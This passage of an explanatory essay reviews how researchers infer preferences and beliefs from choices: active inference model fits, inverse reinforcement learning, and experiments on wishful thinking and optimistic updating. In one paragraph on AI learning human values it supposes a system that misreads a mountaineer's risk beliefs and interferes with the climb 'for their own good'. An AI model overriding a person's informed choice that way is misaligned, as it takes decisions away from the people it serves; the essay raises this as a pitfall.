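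Mehta and colleagues fitted two numbers for each person. One measures how randomly the person chose. The other goes into table C and measures aversion to the unpleasant outcome in points, so someone with an aversion of 4 needs at least 4 points to make up for that outcome.

| | People | Average aversion | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No psychiatric diagnosis | 97 | 3.53 | 3.57 |
| Depression or anxiety | 208 | 2.97 | 3.06 |
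| Substance use disorder | 175 | 1.69 | 1.94 |

Two points would be enough for someone with the substance use group's average aversion, but not for someone with the healthy group's. However, the standard deviations are about as large as the averages, so the groups overlap a great deal. The differences came mainly from the women in the study.

The estimates carry information beyond the choices used to fit them. People's aversion scores were fairly consistent a year later (an intraclass correlation of 0.70, where 1 would be perfect consistency). At that visit, the position the model rated most probable matched the actual choice on 81 per cent of trials, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. People with higher scores also reported trying harder to get away from the unpleasant outcome (a correlation of 0.72), although the fit did not use these reports. But most of the links the group had earlier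 found between these measures and later changes in symptoms did not replicate.

Active inference adds little to this model. Participants could see where they were and what kind of trial it was, so they had no hidden state to learn about. Without information gain, the model amounts to ordinary reward-seeking.

The modellers also assumed what people believed, filling in the probabilities from the instructions. A low aversion score could mean that someone minds unpleasant pictures less, or that they expect the next one to be mild. If someone with the healthy group's average aversion expected the pictures to be about half as unpleasant as they are, they would score roughly 1.7, the average for the substance use group. Participants saw many pictures and could have corrected such an expectation, but the model can't show whether they did.

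### Caring more or resisting a habit

Researchers can also use model comparison to test which part of a person's mind has changed. When people try harder at a task, they might care more about getting it right, or they might suppress a habit that gets in the way. *Understanding mechanisms of voluntary engagement of mental effort using active inference* (Maramotti, Parr and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations with the Stroop task, in which people see a colour word printed in the same colour or a different one. Reading the word is habitual, so naming the print colour takes effort when the two conflict.

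Twenty people did 384 trials each, alternating between runs "with maximum exertion" and runs "as relaxed as possible". The model had a number for the preference for correct answers and another for the habit of reading the word. Maramotti and colleagues fitted these to people's answers and response times, then compared four accounts of what the instruction to try harder had changed:

| What changed | Probability given the data |
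|---|---|
| Preference and habit | 65.3% |
| Preference only | 34.7% |
| Habit only | Negligible |
| Neither | Negligible |

The preference changes in both surviving accounts, so the probability that it changed is close to 100 per cent. The probability that the habit changed is 65.3 per cent, below the 90 per cent that Maramotti and colleagues required. They conclude that trying harder works mainly by increasing motivation.

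That conclusion depends on the preference parameter really measuring motivation. Maramotti and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask people how motivated they were or vary the rewards for good performance, and that a change in one fitted parameter can partly compensate for a change in another. People's ratings of their workload didn't correlate significantly with either parameter. The instruction also had much more effect on speed than on accuracy. People were typically about 100 milliseconds faster when trying hard, but their accuracy never differed by more than 1.7 percentage points. In the model, a stronger preference for being correct makes responses faster, so people who were simply in a hurry might look as if they cared more. (The model has a separate parameter for baseline speed, which should absorb some of this.)

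According to *Decision-Making in Repeated Games*, few researchers have fitted active inference models to social decisions. Such decisions would be even harder to model, because each person's choices also depend on what they believe about other people's preferences.

### The same choices from different minds

The estimate for the player with the boxes assumed the player was sure where the prize was. If the player is unsure, and scores the boxes only by the preferences they satisfy, the log-odds of choosing the red box equal the player's belief that it holds the prize multiplied by the preference strength. A belief of 0.5 and a strength of 2 then fit the player's choices as well as a belief of 1 and a strength of 1. Similarly, the two ferry travellers made the same choices with different priors and costs.

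Expected free energy allows another explanation. A player who is unsure what is in the red box would gain 0.69 units of information by opening it. If this gain counts towards the choice, a preference strength of 0.61 is enough to produce log-odds of 1.

All three players choose red 73 per cent of the time. Now suppose the host tells them, truthfully, that the red box always holds the prize:

| | Belief before | Preference strength | Chooses red before | Chooses red after |
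|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain player | 1 | 1 | 73% | 73% |
| Unsure player | 0.5 | 2 | 73% | 88% |
| Curious player | 0.5 | 0.61 | 73% | 65% |

The news makes no difference to the certain player. The unsure player wants the prize more than the choices had suggested and now goes for it more often. The good news about the prize removes the curious player's main reason for opening the red box and makes that player *less* likely to choose it.

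Before the announcement, these players' choices had the same probabilities, so no number of turns could have told them apart. After the announcement, a fairly short record is informative. If a player chooses red on 35 of the next 40 turns, that record is about 12 times as probable for the unsure player as for the certain one.

Researchers still need this evidence when they compare models using the BIC, which penalizes extra parameters. Fitting the player's belief as well as the preference strength raises the BIC from 121.3 to 125.9, because the extra parameter doesn't improve the fit. But a model that fixes the belief at 1 and one that fixes it at 0.5 both score 121.3, so the BIC can't help a researcher choose between them.

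The randomness of choice causes a similar problem. If γ, the agent's confidence in its scoring, is 2 instead of 1, the certain player needs a preference strength of only 0.5 to make the same choices, and the announcement doesn't change this. Mehta and colleagues avoid this problem by offering different numbers of points, because aversion determines how many points a person needs before changing sides, while randomness determines how consistently they do so.

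An observer who doesn't know how rational the player is faces a worse problem. The player might dislike prizes and be systematically bad at avoiding them. That description fits the choices equally well, since reversing the signs of both the preference and the choice rule leaves every probability unchanged. Choosing the simplest explanation hardly helps, because the reversed description needs only two extra minus signs. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made a general form of this argument in 2018. Most people would reject the reversed description at once because they already assume that players usually try to get what they want.

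### Choices that lead to other choices

Unlike opening a box, which has an immediate result, many choices matter mostly for what they make possible later, which gives an observer more ways to be wrong about the agent's preferences. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields that try to infer preferences from such choices. Economists developed dynamic discrete choice models to predict how people would respond to new policies, and computer scientists developed inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward function that explains an expert's behaviour. Both fields now use much the same formula, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value.

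Under this formula, the log-odds between two actions give only the difference between their values, and each value includes everything the agent expects to follow. Suppose that every day a walker either stays at home or goes to the park, where the only path leads on to a café. The walker goes out 71 per cent of the time, so going out is worth 0.9 more than staying in. The café could have a reward of 1, which is worth 0.9 from home because the walker discounts later rewards by a tenth per step, or the park itself could have a reward of 0.9 and the café none.

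The town then builds a road straight from the walker's home to the café:

| | Walker who values the café | Walker who values the park |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | 16% | 22% |
| Goes to the park | 40% | 55% |
| Takes the road | 44% | 22% |

Before the road opened, no record of the walker's choices could have distinguished the two explanations. Rawat and Rust give the general rule, which comes from work by Andrew Ng and co-authors in 1999. An observer can replace any reward r with

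r(s, a) + d × E[h(s′)] − h(s)

without changing the agent's choices. Here s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the next state, d is the discount factor, and h can be any function of the state. In the example, h is 1 for the park and 0 everywhere else. The rule works only while actions keep leading to the same places, which is why the road exposes the difference.

If the observer doesn't know the walker's beliefs either, even more combinations of preferences and beliefs fit the same behavior. In a problem with ten states and three actions, the choice probabilities contain only 20 independent numbers, while the rewards contain 30 and the walker's beliefs about where each action leads contain another 270.

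Rawat and Rust cite work showing that some questions about what people would do in changed circumstances still have the same answer for every reward function that fits their behaviour. If someone paid the walker an amount worth 0.5 for going to the park, both explanations predict that the walker would go 80 per cent of the time. An economist estimating the effect of a small subsidy may therefore not need to know whether people value the park or the café, though a town planner deciding whether to build the road would.

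### Evidence that separates belief from preference

To tell beliefs and preferences apart, an observer needs to change one while holding the other fixed, or learn one of them from another source. The announcement about the red box changes the player's belief, and the new road changes what the walker's actions lead to. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that an observer who sees the same agent in two environments can recover its rewards up to a constant, if actions have different enough consequences in each. The observer still has to know what the agent believes about each environment.

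When an agent's preference is obvious, researchers can instead infer its beliefs from what it does. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumes a server values winning the game at 1 and losing it at 0. Under that assumption, the direction of each serve is evidence of how the server thinks direction affects the chance of winning.

Economists more often fix the beliefs by assuming that people's expectations match the true probabilities. If the red box held the prize half the time, and the player had learned this, a choice rate of 73 per cent would mean a preference strength of 2. The assumption is reasonable for people with long experience of a stable situation, but least reasonable for psychiatric patients whose expectations may be part of the disorder.

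Another approach is to assume that one option has a known value. In one study that Rawat and Rust describe, readers of serial fiction could stop reading at any point, and the researchers set the value of stopping to zero. This fixes the value of everything else. But if the assumed value is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong too, even though the model still fits the choices perfectly.

The simplest method may be to ask people how likely they think each outcome is. If the player says 0.5, the researcher can infer a preference strength of 2. The answer has to be accurate, however, because a player who believed 0.5 but said 0.8 would appear to have a strength of only 1.25. Researchers sometimes use bets to encourage honest answers, but people's choices between bets also depend on how much they value the money, which can vary with the outcome. Economists call this state-dependent utility.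 Suppose money is worth twice as much to a farmer in a drought, and the farmer is indifferent between winning £10 if there is a drought and £10 if there isn't. The farmer believes the chance of a drought is one in three, but a researcher who assumed that money was worth the same either way would infer 50 per cent.

Telling people the odds doesn't always determine what they believe either. Suppose an agent's forecasts are biased towards the outcomes it prefers, and its preference strength is 2. The host says that the red box has a 50 per cent chance of holding the prize. If the agent multiplies this forecast by its preferences and rescales, it puts the chance at 88 per cent and chooses red 85 per cent of the time. An observer who assumed that the agent accepted the host's figure would infer a preference strength of 3.5. Telling the agent that the prize is certainly in the red box avoids this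 error, because optimism can't raise a probability of 1.

People's beliefs also change as they gain experience, which most methods of inverse reinforcement learning ignore. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, call the usual assumption that people act almost optimally "a big limitation". They study an observer who watches someone still learning how to get what they want. They prove that particular methods will work for some kinds of learner and that no such guarantee is possible for others.

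In the box example, an observer who misjudges what a player believes can also misjudge what the player prefers. Suppose a player with a preference strength of 2 starts out unsure and discovers halfway through that the red box always holds the prize. The player chooses red 73 per cent of the time before the discovery and 88 per cent after it. An observer who assumed the player was certain throughout would see an average of 81 per cent and infer a strength of 1.4. If the observer knew what the player had seen and when, they could infer the correct strength from the rise, as they could with the announcement.

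### Learning a preference distribution from an expert

An engineer may care less about what an expert wants than about getting a machine to do the same job. *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* describes an active inference method for this, in which a neural network learns to predict an expert's next observation from the current one. The agent uses these predictions as its preference distribution, so it seeks the observations that an expert in its position would probably see next.

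The method suits tasks in which what the agent should prefer changes along the way. The usual preference distribution, centred on the final goal, discourages the mountain car from first backing away from it. The network instead learns from the expert that a car at the bottom of the valley should next be a little further back.

The experiments used 5,000 pairs of successive observations and averaged results over 50 runs. They covered three standard control problems: the mountain car, a pole to balance on a cart, and a jointed arm to swing upwards. On the mountain car, agents with a fixed goal learned very little, while those with learned preferences succeeded. The method also did better than maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an established technique, on both problems where the two were compared. But behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's action in each situation, did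 about as well on the mountain car and better on the balancing task. The information bonus made little difference to the final results, and on the balancing task agents learned faster at first without it.

The paper also claims that this approach stops inverse reinforcement learning from being "ill-posed", meaning that it has more than one solution. The approach produces a single answer, but only by adopting a convention for choosing among the rewards that fit. Applied to the walker, it would learn that someone at home is next in the park with probability 0.71 and still at home with probability 0.29. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by 0.9, and the step from the park to the café is certain, so its log probability is zero. Apart from a constant, these log probabilities are the preferences of the walker who values the park, even if the real walker only wanted coffee. When the road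 opened, the agent would avoid it, because the expert had never gone straight from home to the café.

This didn't matter in the experiments, because the agents worked in the same environment as the expert. Rawat and Rust describe a case where it did. One program learned to control a simulated four-legged ant by matching an expert's overall pattern of behaviour, and it failed completely when researchers disabled two of the legs. Another program, which learned a reward separate from its expectations about the future, developed a new crawling gait.

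### Learning human values from choices

Fitting rewards to behaviour can work on a very large scale. Rawat and Rust report that a model of route preferences improved the quality of Google Maps' recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. The model had 360 million parameters and used data from 110 million trips. Drivers usually know their roads fairly well, and the model recommends the kind of journey it learned from, so confusing drivers' beliefs with their preferences does limited harm.

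An AI system that acted on people's values more broadly would have less protection. It would often know things they didn't, and it could open up options they had never had. In those conditions, explanations that fit the same record start to have different implications. Suppose an assistant knows that the red box holds the prize, and can get it for the player by giving up something the player values at 1.5. This is a good trade for a player with a preference strength of 2 and a bad one for a player with a strength of 1. The assistant can't tell which player it has from a record of choices at 73 per cent, however long the record is.

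Writing preferences as a distribution doesn't remove the ambiguity between preferences and beliefs as explanations of behavior. Keeping beliefs in separate tables may help, because it is then natural to treat the beliefs as unknown too. An observer whose model fixes the agent's beliefs as accurate has to explain every mistake as a preference. If someone unknowingly drinks from a contaminated tap, the observer will conclude that the person doesn't mind being ill.

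Letting beliefs vary freely creates the opposite problem. A system could explain a mountaineer's climb by supposing that the mountaineer underestimates the risk, and then interfere for the mountaineer's own good. If it instead gave the mountaineer the accident figures and the mountaineer still climbed, it would have some evidence that the mountaineer understood the risk and wanted to climb.

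## Testing in people whether wanting something makes it seem likelier

Psychologists studied the link between desire and belief long before active inference existed. The usual method is to give people a reason to want an outcome and then ask how likely they think it is. The results bear on a claim by Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, quoted by Yon and colleagues, that there is "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". If the same state is both a desire and a prediction, a new desire should change what people expect.

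### What each design predicts

Suppose a couple are getting married outdoors on Saturday and want dry weather. The forecast gives a 30 per cent chance of rain. Their florist has seen the same forecast and doesn't care whether it rains.

If the couple work like the standard planner, with preferences in a separate table C, they will agree with the florist that the chance of rain is 30 per cent. If their forecasts lean towards their preferences, they will give a lower figure. For example, if they prefer dry weather by four to one, multiply the forecast by that preference and rescale, they will put the chance of rain at about 10 per cent. If they have a single state that serves as both preference and forecast, they should also go below 30 per cent, because wanting a dry day would mean expecting one.

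If the forecast worsens to a 90 per cent chance of rain, the planner couple say 90 per cent, the couple with biased forecasts say 69 per cent, and both still want dry weather as much as before. The single-state couple must either discount the forecast or want a dry day less.

Nearly all the experiments change what people want and measure what they expect. Finding no effect of desire counts against both the biased forecaster and the single-state design. An effect doesn't show which of those two is right, and it doesn't rule out the planner either, since a desire might distort a separate belief indirectly, perhaps by leading the couple to look for a sunnier forecast.

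Some common findings are even less informative. Before the 1932 presidential election, 93 per cent of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73 per cent of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, point out that the same information might have shaped both the preference and the expectation, or that people might have come to prefer the candidate they expected to win. Optimism alone isn't evidence that desire affects expectation, because people may underestimate their risk of a disease through ignorance. Outcomes that people can influence are also poor tests, because a runner who badly wants to win will train harder and is right to expect a better result.

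This last point makes one version of the single-state view hard to test. According to *Playfulness and the meaningful life*, the confident expectations that serve as goals tend to concern states the agent believes it can bring about. The couple can't control the weather, so on this version their wish needn't affect their forecast. Where people have control, the planner also predicts higher expectations. Experiments with uncontrollable outcomes therefore test only the broader claim that desires in general are predictions.

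### Guesses and probabilities

In 1951 the psychologist Marks asked children whether they expected to draw a picture card from a pack. When only one card in ten was a picture, almost half expected one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them a point. Adults show a smaller effect. When Irwin repeated the experiment with undergraduates in 1953, 61 per cent expected the marked card when it would win points and 48 per cent when it would lose them.

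Krizan and Windschitl combined the later experiments and found that the effect depends heavily on what the experimenter asks for:

| What people gave | Samples | People | Effect of wanting the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guess in a game of chance | 12 | 841 | Odds ratio 2.26 (95% interval 1.89 to 2.71) |
| A probability or confidence rating in a game of chance | 9 | 286 | 0.01 standard deviations (−0.10 to 0.12) |
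| A probability for a contest or other realistic event | 5 | 409 | 0.20 standard deviations (0.08 to 0.31) |

An odds ratio of 2.26 is roughly what you would get if 60 per cent of people guessed "marked" when they wanted a marked card and 40 per cent did when they didn't. Yet wanting the card made almost no difference to how probable people thought it was. *The Desirability Bias In Predictions* explains this difference between guesses and probability judgments as biased guessing. If half the cards are marked, neither guess is more likely to be right, so people name the card they hope for while still judging the odds realistically.

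Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995), in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, tested in several ways whether wanting an outcome makes people judge it more probable. In four experiments, people saw a grid or a jar of beads in two colours and estimated the chance of drawing one colour at random. Their estimates were no higher when that colour would win them money than when it would lose them money. In two of the four, estimates were lower when the colour would win them money, by 0.45 and 0.63 standard deviations as calculated by Krizan and Windschitl.

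Bar-Hillel and Budescu then used short stories about two rivals, such as parents fighting for custody of a child. Making one rival more appealing didn't make readers think that rival more likely to win. Promising readers a ticket for a $75 lottery if a particular rival won had a slight effect (0.15 standard deviations). In a final experiment, people could win a prize if the Dow Jones share index moved by more than 20 points in a week, or if it didn't. The prize made no difference to their estimates, though offering $20 to the most accurate person may have suppressed any bias.

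The results for realistic events also vary widely. When an experimenter put people into arbitrary teams for a darts contest, they rated their own team's chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than the opposing team rated them. But in Krizan and Windschitl's own trivia contest, people who would earn more if their teammate won were too optimistic about easy categories, such as fast food chains, and too pessimistic about hard ones, such as baroque music. Desire can't explain why the errors went in opposite directions, because they wanted their teammate to win in both cases. They may have thought about how much their teammate knew and forgotten that the opponent faced the same questions.

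Small cash prizes may be a poor test of a theory whose usual examples are hunger and cold. One experiment in the review varied a bodily need instead. People could win a hamburger by picking the winning card from ten, and the experimenters made half of them hungry beforehand. The hungry people were 0.40 standard deviations more confident of winning. This result fits the single-state view better than any other from the games of chance. But it is only one experiment, and people who pick their own card may feel they have some influence over the result.

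A defender could also say that card games leave no room for bias, because anyone who sees that half the cards are marked knows the odds. But an expectation that evidence overrides so easily couldn't serve as a goal. The cold animal discussed earlier kept shivering only because its prediction of 37°C outweighed the signals from its nerves.

Later experiments have given more support to the idea of a desirability bias. *Not by desire alone* reports that researchers found the bias when they assigned desires at random, and when they offered as much as $50 for accuracy. Some of that evidence comes from football fans, who stayed optimistic about their own teams even when offered the $50 reward. The reward makes it less likely that the fans were just voicing support, but the researchers didn't assign them their teams, so the optimism may come from knowing more flattering facts about their own side.

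### Shocks and losses

Most of these experiments offered people something to gain. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) suspected that people are more likely to deceive themselves about something they dread. In five experiments, they showed 1,714 people patterns on a screen and paid them for identifying the patterns correctly. In the first four, one kind of pattern meant a one in three chance of an electric shock or a loss of money within the next eight seconds, and the other kind was safe. The participants' answers did not affect the shock or loss.

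If people see what they want to see, they should be more accurate on the safe patterns than on the threatening ones. The last column gives that difference in percentage points:

| | People | Task | At stake | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 60 | Which way one grating tilts | Electric shock | 4.1 |
| Experiment 2 | 221 | The same | Losing 10p or £5 | 16.5 |
| Experiment 3 | 426 | Which way eight gratings mostly tilt | Losing £1 | 4.3 |
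| Experiment 4 | 407 | Which colour most of 100 dots are | Losing £1 | 8.5 |
| Experiment 5, losses | 300 | Which way one grating tilts | Losing 50p | About 14 |
| Experiment 5, gains | 300 | The same | Gaining 50p | About −5 |

People in Experiment 1 also reported how confident they were, and earned rewards for honest answers. On average they put the chance that they had seen the shock pattern at 48.6 per cent, when the true figure was 50 per cent. So hoping to avoid a shock did shift their beliefs, but only by about one and a half points. The 16.5-point gap in Experiment 2 means that people reported the loss pattern about 42 per cent of the time, although it appeared half the time.

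The bias was stronger when the patterns were harder to identify, as one would expect if a desired prediction fills in for weak evidence. It is harder for the single-state and biased-forecast designs to explain why the size of the loss hardly mattered. Raising it from 10p to £5 increased the bias by about 2.7 points, a difference that could easily be chance. Suppose a biased forecaster has log preferences proportional to money and evenly balanced evidence. If a threatened loss of 10p lowers its estimate for the loss pattern from 50 to 47 per cent, a loss of £5 should lower it to about a quarter of one per cent. The prediction is less extreme if people judge losses relative to what they have, because Engelmann and colleagues gave them 50p to start with in one case and £25 in the other, so each loss took a fifth of their money. But people still reported more anxiety about the larger loss.

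The other awkward result is the reversal for gains. In Experiment 5, half the people began with £16 and lost 50p for each loss pattern, and half began with nothing and gained 50p for each gain pattern. Both groups could expect to finish with £8. If C ranges over final amounts of money, the two groups had the same preferences, yet the loss group was optimistic and the gain group slightly pessimistic. A defender could let C range over changes in money instead, which would allow losses to weigh more than gains. That could explain a weaker bias for gains but not a reversed one.

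Engelmann and colleagues think the reversal may come from hedging. Someone who says "no gain" will collect the accuracy bonus if the gain doesn't come, which softens the disappointment. In support of this, they found no significant reversal among people who described themselves as risk-loving. If hedging is the explanation, some of the apparent pessimism is in people's answers rather than their beliefs.

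### Whether desire changes the answer or the evidence

The same doubt applies to optimistic answers. In a 2006 experiment by Emily Balcetis and David Dunning, people saw an ambiguous figure that could be a B or a 13, after learning that one reading would get them a drink they preferred. They tended to report the reading they wanted. But the figure had no correct reading, so the experimenters couldn't pay for accuracy, and people may have thought their answer would determine which drink they got.

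A desire could bias what a person reports in two ways. It could give the wanted answer a head start, so that the person needs less evidence to choose it, or it could make each piece of evidence look more favourable. Suppose a head start adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the wanted answer once, while distortion adds 0.1 with each piece of evidence. The head start has the larger effect after one piece, but after 20 pieces the distortion has added 2 and the head start still only 0.5. Researchers can tell the two apart by comparing quick decisions with slow ones.

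Yuan Chang Leong and co-authors tried to separate these two kinds of bias in 2019. Engelmann and colleagues describe the result as showing that monetary prizes affect visual perception, and as giving evidence about where in the brain the distortion occurs. A distorted percept is the finding here closest to what a single-state design predicts, since in that design the cold animal's goal also changed how warm it felt. But a planner could show the same distortion if wanting something draws attention to signs of it. Attention would then change the quality of the evidence, while the preference stayed in a separate table.

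The dot-counting task in Experiment 4 suggests that people can overcome the bias. Participants could look at the dots for up to 40 seconds. Those who said they always counted them showed no significant wishful thinking and were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for those who never counted. Larger accuracy bonuses reduced the bias only in people who responded by counting. In the other tasks, where trying harder didn't improve accuracy, even a bonus 200 times as large made no difference.

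### Good news and bad news

Another kind of experiment measures how people change their minds. Participants estimate their own risk of misfortunes such as card fraud, learn how common each one is, and estimate their risk again. Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan reported in 2011 that people revise their estimates more after unexpectedly good news than after unexpectedly bad news.

A prior that resists bad news because it is precise also resists good news, so an optimistic prior's resistance to revision does not explain this result, though it seems to. Suppose someone expects a risk of 30 per cent with a precision of 4, and the news has a precision of 1. Good news of 20 per cent lowers the estimate to 28, and bad news of 40 per cent raises it to 32. Making the prior more precise shrinks both changes equally.

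Critics have argued that the asymmetry may not be a bias at all. Engelmann and colleagues note that the original experiments didn't vary what people wanted, and cite papers by Punit Shah and co-authors (2016) and Jason Burton and co-authors (2022) for the objection that ordinary Bayesian updating could explain the results. An example shows how this can happen. Two people think that the average risk of an illness is 30 per cent. Family history doubles the first person's odds, and good health halves the second person's. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly when they learn the true average:

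| | Family history | Good health |
|---|---|---|
| Own risk before the news | 46.2% | 17.6% |
| Own risk if the average is 20% | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| Own risk if the average is 40% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| Change after good news | 12.8 points | 6.5 points |
| Change after bad news | 11.0 points | 7.4 points |

The person with the family history looks optimistic and the healthy person looks pessimistic, though neither is biased. Experimenters therefore have to compare the changes people make to their estimates with the changes Bayes' rule would produce from the same starting estimates.

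The table also applies to the design with biased forecasts. An agent that prefers good health to illness by two to one halves its odds of illness, just as the healthy person does. Its estimates are always too low, but they move further after bad news than after good news. This kind of wishful thinking should therefore produce optimistic beliefs without optimistic updating, at least for risks below one half.

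*Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* compared belief updating with Bayes' rule in 27 participants, who estimated their risk of 80 unpleasant events. Their estimates moved 1.1 points further after good news than after bad (0.48 standard deviations), whereas Bayesian updating would have moved them 0.9 points further after bad news. So these data showed a real bias of about two points. The estimates also moved less than Bayes' rule required, by 3.5 points after good news and 5.5 after bad.

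*Optimistic update bias holds firm* replies to Shah and co-authors, who considered an optimistic bias unlikely outside special cases such as sports fans and smokers. It argues that their experiments had methodological flaws and that the asymmetry survives once these are corrected. Burton and co-authors had reported the same asymmetry for neutral events. If so, wanting couldn't be the cause, because people don't care how neutral events turn out. *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* reports a failure to replicate their finding. That removes one reason to think the method alone produces the asymmetry, but neutral events differ from feared ones in more than desirability.

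Experiments on winning prizes give weaker support to the idea that wanting something makes it seem likelier. Engelmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Kai Barron that found no asymmetry between responses to good and bad news when people updated their estimates of their chances of winning money. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, a September 2026 paper on motivated reasoning, still describes the evidence for asymmetric updating as mixed, even for beliefs about oneself.

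### How a desire could bias a separate belief

Bar-Hillel and Budescu concluded that desires affect which evidence comes to mind but not how people weigh it. Suppose a fan could think of five reasons why a team will win and five why it will lose, each changing the odds by a factor of 1.5. If the fan recalls equal numbers of each, the probability of a win is 50 per cent. If the fan recalls four reasons for winning and only two for losing, it is 69 per cent, although the fan has weighed each reason correctly. With a jar of beads, people have nothing to recall because all the evidence is in view, which would explain why the bias was missing there. A 1999 experiment by W. P. Klein, which Krizan and Windschitl review, fits this account. A $15 prize for one contestant's victory raised people's estimates only after they had learned that the contestant had won the first of ten rounds.

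Sometimes a prize may make an outcome seem likelier just by drawing attention to it. Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar (2008), in *Predicting World Cup Results*, promised football forecasters money if a certain team won, and the forecasters rated that team likelier to win. But in a follow-up, making a team salient without promising money also raised forecasters' estimates of its chances. Bar-Hillel and colleagues concluded that salience was the simpler explanation for both results.

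Another explanation is that people enjoy pleasant beliefs for their own sake. In Engelmann and colleagues' model, a person feels less anxious by believing that a shock is unlikely, and weighs this relief against the consequences of being wrong and the effort of self-deception. The model needs separate beliefs and desires, since the person has one estimate before the self-deception and a more comfortable one afterwards. It correctly predicted that ambiguity would increase the bias. It also predicted that larger bonuses would reduce the bias and larger losses would increase it, but the experiments gave little support to either prediction. Engelmann and colleagues therefore suggest that self-deception takes no effort up to a limit set by the quality of the evidence, and is impossible beyond it.

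Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, build a similar idea into active inference. Their agent has preferences over its own beliefs as well as over its observations. When evidence arrives, it chooses the new belief that maximises

U + α × accuracy − λ × D[new belief ‖ old belief]

U is how much the agent likes holding the belief, accuracy is how well the belief explains the evidence, and the KL divergence is the cost of changing its mind. The numbers α and λ set the weights of the last two. When U rises in proportion to the probability of the favoured state, with u as the rate, the best new belief has

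log-odds = old log-odds + (α/λ) × evidence + u/λ

The desire therefore acts like an extra piece of evidence. Suppose a patient thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a treatment has worked, and then gets a test result that is twice as likely if it has failed. Bayes' rule lowers the chance to 18 per cent. If u, α and λ are all 1, the patient ends up at 37 per cent, more hopeful than before the bad result. If α and λ are both 10, the patient ends up at 19 per cent. Hyland and Albarracin show in simulation that two agents with opposite wishes can start from the same belief, see the same evidence and end up with very different beliefs.

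They report no experiments on people, and they model only single updates. If the same rule applied repeatedly, ten test results that revealed nothing would raise the patient's confidence from 30 per cent to 99.99 per cent. The model also distinguishes wanting to believe something from wanting it to be true. A patient who wants to recover but takes no comfort in false hope has a u of zero and updates correctly. The model accounts for motivated belief within active inference by giving the agent an additional preference, not by merging its preferences with its beliefs.

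In *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias*, Fisher, Whyte and Hohwy (2025) put the bias that psychologists measure into the agent's beliefs about the world, where it can vary while the preferences in table C stay the same. Their agent has a hidden state that can be optimistic or pessimistic, and in the optimistic state table A links its situation more precisely to good outcomes. In their simulations, the agent then learns more from good news than from bad. They say that a model with preferences alone doesn't capture this pattern. They accept that every active inference agent is optimistic in a weaker sense, because it chooses plans in the belief that they will satisfy its preferences.

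In *Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible*, Melnikoff and Strohminger (2024) argue that wishful thinking need not be irrational, because setting a goal gives people extra information in the form of feelings. For example, two lawyers might read the same file and start out thinking the defendant equally likely to be guilty or innocent. The defence lawyer feels encouraged by signs of innocence, and the prosecutor by signs of guilt. If each treats that feeling as evidence that multiplies the odds of their preferred verdict by 1.5, the defence lawyer puts the chance of innocence at 60 per cent and the prosecutor puts it at 40 per cent, and both have used Bayes' rule. They report support for their model in five experiments.

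The calculation is Bayesian, but its input is questionable. A feeling is evidence of innocence only if it is more common when defendants are innocent. If the goal would have made the defence lawyer feel encouraged whether or not the defendant was innocent, the correct factor is 1. Borghi and Shankar (2025) checked the analyses in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*. They found that the results of the first three experiments held up even when they included people who had failed attention checks, but they couldn't find data for the fourth and could reproduce only part of the fifth. Their findings support the reported link between feelings and beliefs, but not the claim that people are right to treat the feelings as evidence.

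### Fear and pessimism

Many people expect the things they most want to avoid. A nervous flyer wants a safe flight at least as much as the other passengers do, yet may think a crash far more likely. If the strength of a desire equaled the probability a person gives to the outcome, the nervous flyer would have to care less about landing safely than they do. A planner can easily represent the flyer with an ordinary preference for safety in C and exaggerated probabilities of danger in its other tables.

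This example doesn't show that fear makes outcomes seem likelier, because nervous flyers may have become nervous by overestimating the danger. In *How prevalent is wishful thinking?* (2010), Vosgerau proposed that arousal makes both hoped-for and feared outcomes seem more probable, because people mistake it for a sign that the outcome will happen. Laura de Molière and Adam Harris couldn't replicate the effect in 2016, and their meta-analysis suggested there was none.

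In Engelmann and colleagues' experiments, greater anxiety was associated with more wishful thinking. Each extra point on a five-point anxiety scale went with about 1.6 points more bias, though the evidence for this was weak. People who reported more defensive pessimism, the habit of expecting the worst to avoid disappointment, showed slightly less wishful thinking, but this link was clear only after the researchers excluded participants who had found the instructions difficult. Fear can thus give people reason both to believe they are safe and to prepare for the worst, and which one prevails may differ from person to person.

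Some psychologists hold that depressed people judge their prospects more accurately than others, which could make depression a cleaner comparison. In *Depressive realism*, Moore and Fresco (2012) combined 75 studies of 7,305 people and found an effect size of 0.15 in studies with no objective standard of accuracy, but only 0.03 in studies that had one. Fisher and colleagues simulate depression as a loss of optimism caused by repeated bad and stressful events in childhood. In their model, a depressed person can want good things as much as anyone and still not expect them. But depressed people often lose interest in things they used to enjoy, so their preferences may change too, and a questionnaire about expectations wouldn't reveal that.

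### How each design fares

Of these findings, the contrast between guesses and probabilities fits the planner best, because the planner allows people to want a marked card badly and still put its chance at one half. The shock and loss experiments fit only with an added mechanism, such as attention, selective recall or relief from anxiety. That flexibility is a weakness, since a planner with enough added mechanisms could fit almost any result. The better evidence for separate states is that, even when the desire stays the same, the bias changes with whether people count the dots and whether they must search their memories for evidence.

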